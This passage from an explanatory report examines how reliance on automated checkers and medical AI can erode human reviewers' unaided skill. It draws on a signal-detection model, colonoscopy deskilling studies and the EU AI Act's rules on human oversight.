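The study assumes, but does not show, that ordinary checks find half of the hidden errors. A worker who only rereads the file has no more evidence of an undisclosed job than the AI has. She would have to interview the applicant again or look up other records, which might take more than ten minutes.

The time saved by using flags also depends on the assumptions. Checking flags takes about eight minutes per corrected error. The simulation allows 20 minutes for each ordinary check, so if one in ten covers a part of a case with an error, ordinary checking takes 200 minutes per success. But in one state that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced workers checked both earned and other income in under five minutes per case. Halving the simulation's time for ordinary checks reduces the time ratio from about seven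 to 3.5, so combined review still takes less time.

Flags can also distract workers from other errors in the same case. In the main version of combined review, workers do not search a flagged case for anything else, which is one reason the District of Columbia narrowly fails to get below the limit. When they also search the unflagged parts of those cases, all 27 jurisdictions get below it, but usually at a higher cost.

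### Why a better checker can leave people with less skill

People who use an automated checker every day may lose the ability to work without it. Gan and Gan show that an organisation can have good reasons to let this happen, even if it foresees the loss and bears the full cost of every error.

In a signal-detection model, the evidence about an output is the sum of what anyone could see, what trained skill adds and what the automated checker adds. Additional evidence has diminishing returns, so more human skill makes little difference when a good checker already provides a lot of evidence.

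For example, suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors on their own and wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs. In the model, one more unit of skill raises their unaided detection rate to 61%. With a weak checker, the same unit raises it from 72% to 79%. With a strong one, it raises it from 99.6% to 99.7%, which may be too small a gain to justify the training.

In the illustration, skill fades by 15% per period, and the organisation can replace what is lost through training or by having people do some routine work without automation. The table shows what the organisation chooses with each of three checkers, and what happens if the checker fails after working for a long time.

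| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organisation gives its staff no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, they catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no special training would catch. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once.

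The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long history that includes interruptions, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. During interruptions alone, the organisation misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. The average would matter little if an attacker could choose when to introduce errors, because the attacker would wait for the checker to fail.

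An organisation that bears only part of the harm maintains even less skill. With the medium checker, an organisation bearing 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors when an interruption begins, instead of 50%.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the table does not predict how far detection would fall in a real organisation. The direction of the effect also depends on human skill adding evidence while the checker is working. If people mattered only when the checker failed, improving it would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The returns to evidence must also diminish, which they always do in the model when the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. At lower rates, it is enough that the working checker and untrained people together catch at least half of the errors.

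Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing results that only an expert can interpret. Improving such a tool could give the organisation a reason to train people more. Skill may also survive without routine work if exercises or simulations replace the lost practice cheaply.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) gives another reason why skill is harder to maintain as AI improves. In the model, people learn only when the AI fails, so as failures become rarer, they have to work through a larger share of cases themselves to meet enough of them. If skill fades as fast as people would learn from an AI that always failed, they must work through 91% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. Planted errors could greatly reduce this workload, because an organisation can supply as many as people need for practice.

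### What an organisation can do when the checker fails

One immediate response is to accept more false alarms. Reviewers then catch more errors because they flag outputs more readily, although they are no better at telling good outputs from bad ones. For reviewers at the low skill level associated with the strong checker, raising the share of correct outputs they may flag from 5% to 20% increases error detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%.

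Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which ten are wrong. They now catch about five errors instead of two, but false alarms rise from about 50 to 198. This trade-off may be acceptable for a short time if the organisation can hold the flagged outputs until the checker works again, but it makes less sense if someone has to investigate each flag immediately.

Retraining takes too long to protect the first decisions after a failure. Suppose that reviewers need one unit of skill, lose 10% of their skill each period, and benefit from new training only after four periods. If they start with exactly one unit, they have 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. To have enough skill until the training takes effect, they must have 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units, before the failure.

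The reserve can be smaller if training is already under way, if unaided checking during the interruption keeps people in practice, or if outside experts can arrive sooner. An organisation that can safely suspend the work may need no reserve.

The typical length of interruptions matters as well as their total length. A checker that fails often but briefly can be down for as much of the year as one that rarely fails but takes months to restore. During a long interruption, new training has time to become useful before the checker returns, so average availability is little help to a manager deciding how much skill to maintain.

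An organisation could instead require its reviewers to be able to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's illustration, this requirement adds nothing to the combined cost of errors and skill maintenance with the weak and medium checkers, because the organisation already maintains enough skill to meet it. With the strong checker, the requirement raises the combined cost by about 15%, but the total is still about a third lower than with the medium checker.

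To enforce such a requirement, the organisation would have to test people with the checker switched off, using planted errors if real ones are too rare. A test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases can distinguish reviewers who catch half of the errors from those who catch 90%, but it is too small to detect the skill they lose in a single period. Testing the checker alone on the same cases would also show whether it has become less accurate.

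### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people get worse at unaided checking comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI polyp detection in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

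A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But in January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each patient.

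The AI-assisted examinations are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average, so either the AI helped much less here or something lowered detection in both groups.

Even if exposure to AI caused the decline, the study does not show that doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, so the doctors may have looked less carefully when the AI was off. In the model, they may have moved down the same detection curve instead of dropping to a lower one. A manager could reverse a fall in effort quickly, but lost skill would require retraining.

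In a response in the same journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing the whole lining of the colon. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need without AI. Replying to them and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. Bauer notes that the study's causal interpretation remains contested and that the paper now carries a corrigendum.

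A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
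|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was taken away, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a modest fall, to about 23%, and a small rise.

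The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss might occur during exposure to AI and then fade. If so, a reviewer whose checker fails unexpectedly would be more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, who had time to adjust.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year Japanese study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies, which also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study was done at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

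A clinical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Gan and Gan propose a stronger test, in which teams receive an automated checker in random order and researchers regularly test them without it. Researchers could compare teams that have the checker with those still waiting for it, to separate its effect from changes that affect everyone. Recording the time spent on each test case would also help distinguish lost skill from reduced effort.

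### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

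These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Neither article sets the share of errors that overseers must catch. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how organisations should maintain overseers' competence once AI does the routine work, or verify that competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable. An organisation could give its reviewers a course and the authority to reject outputs, yet never measure how many errors they miss.

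US rules for nuclear reactor operators are more specific about practice. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Each year, operators must also pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

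van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals, with scheduled practice while the AI is off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Aviation shows why someone also has to record the practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.
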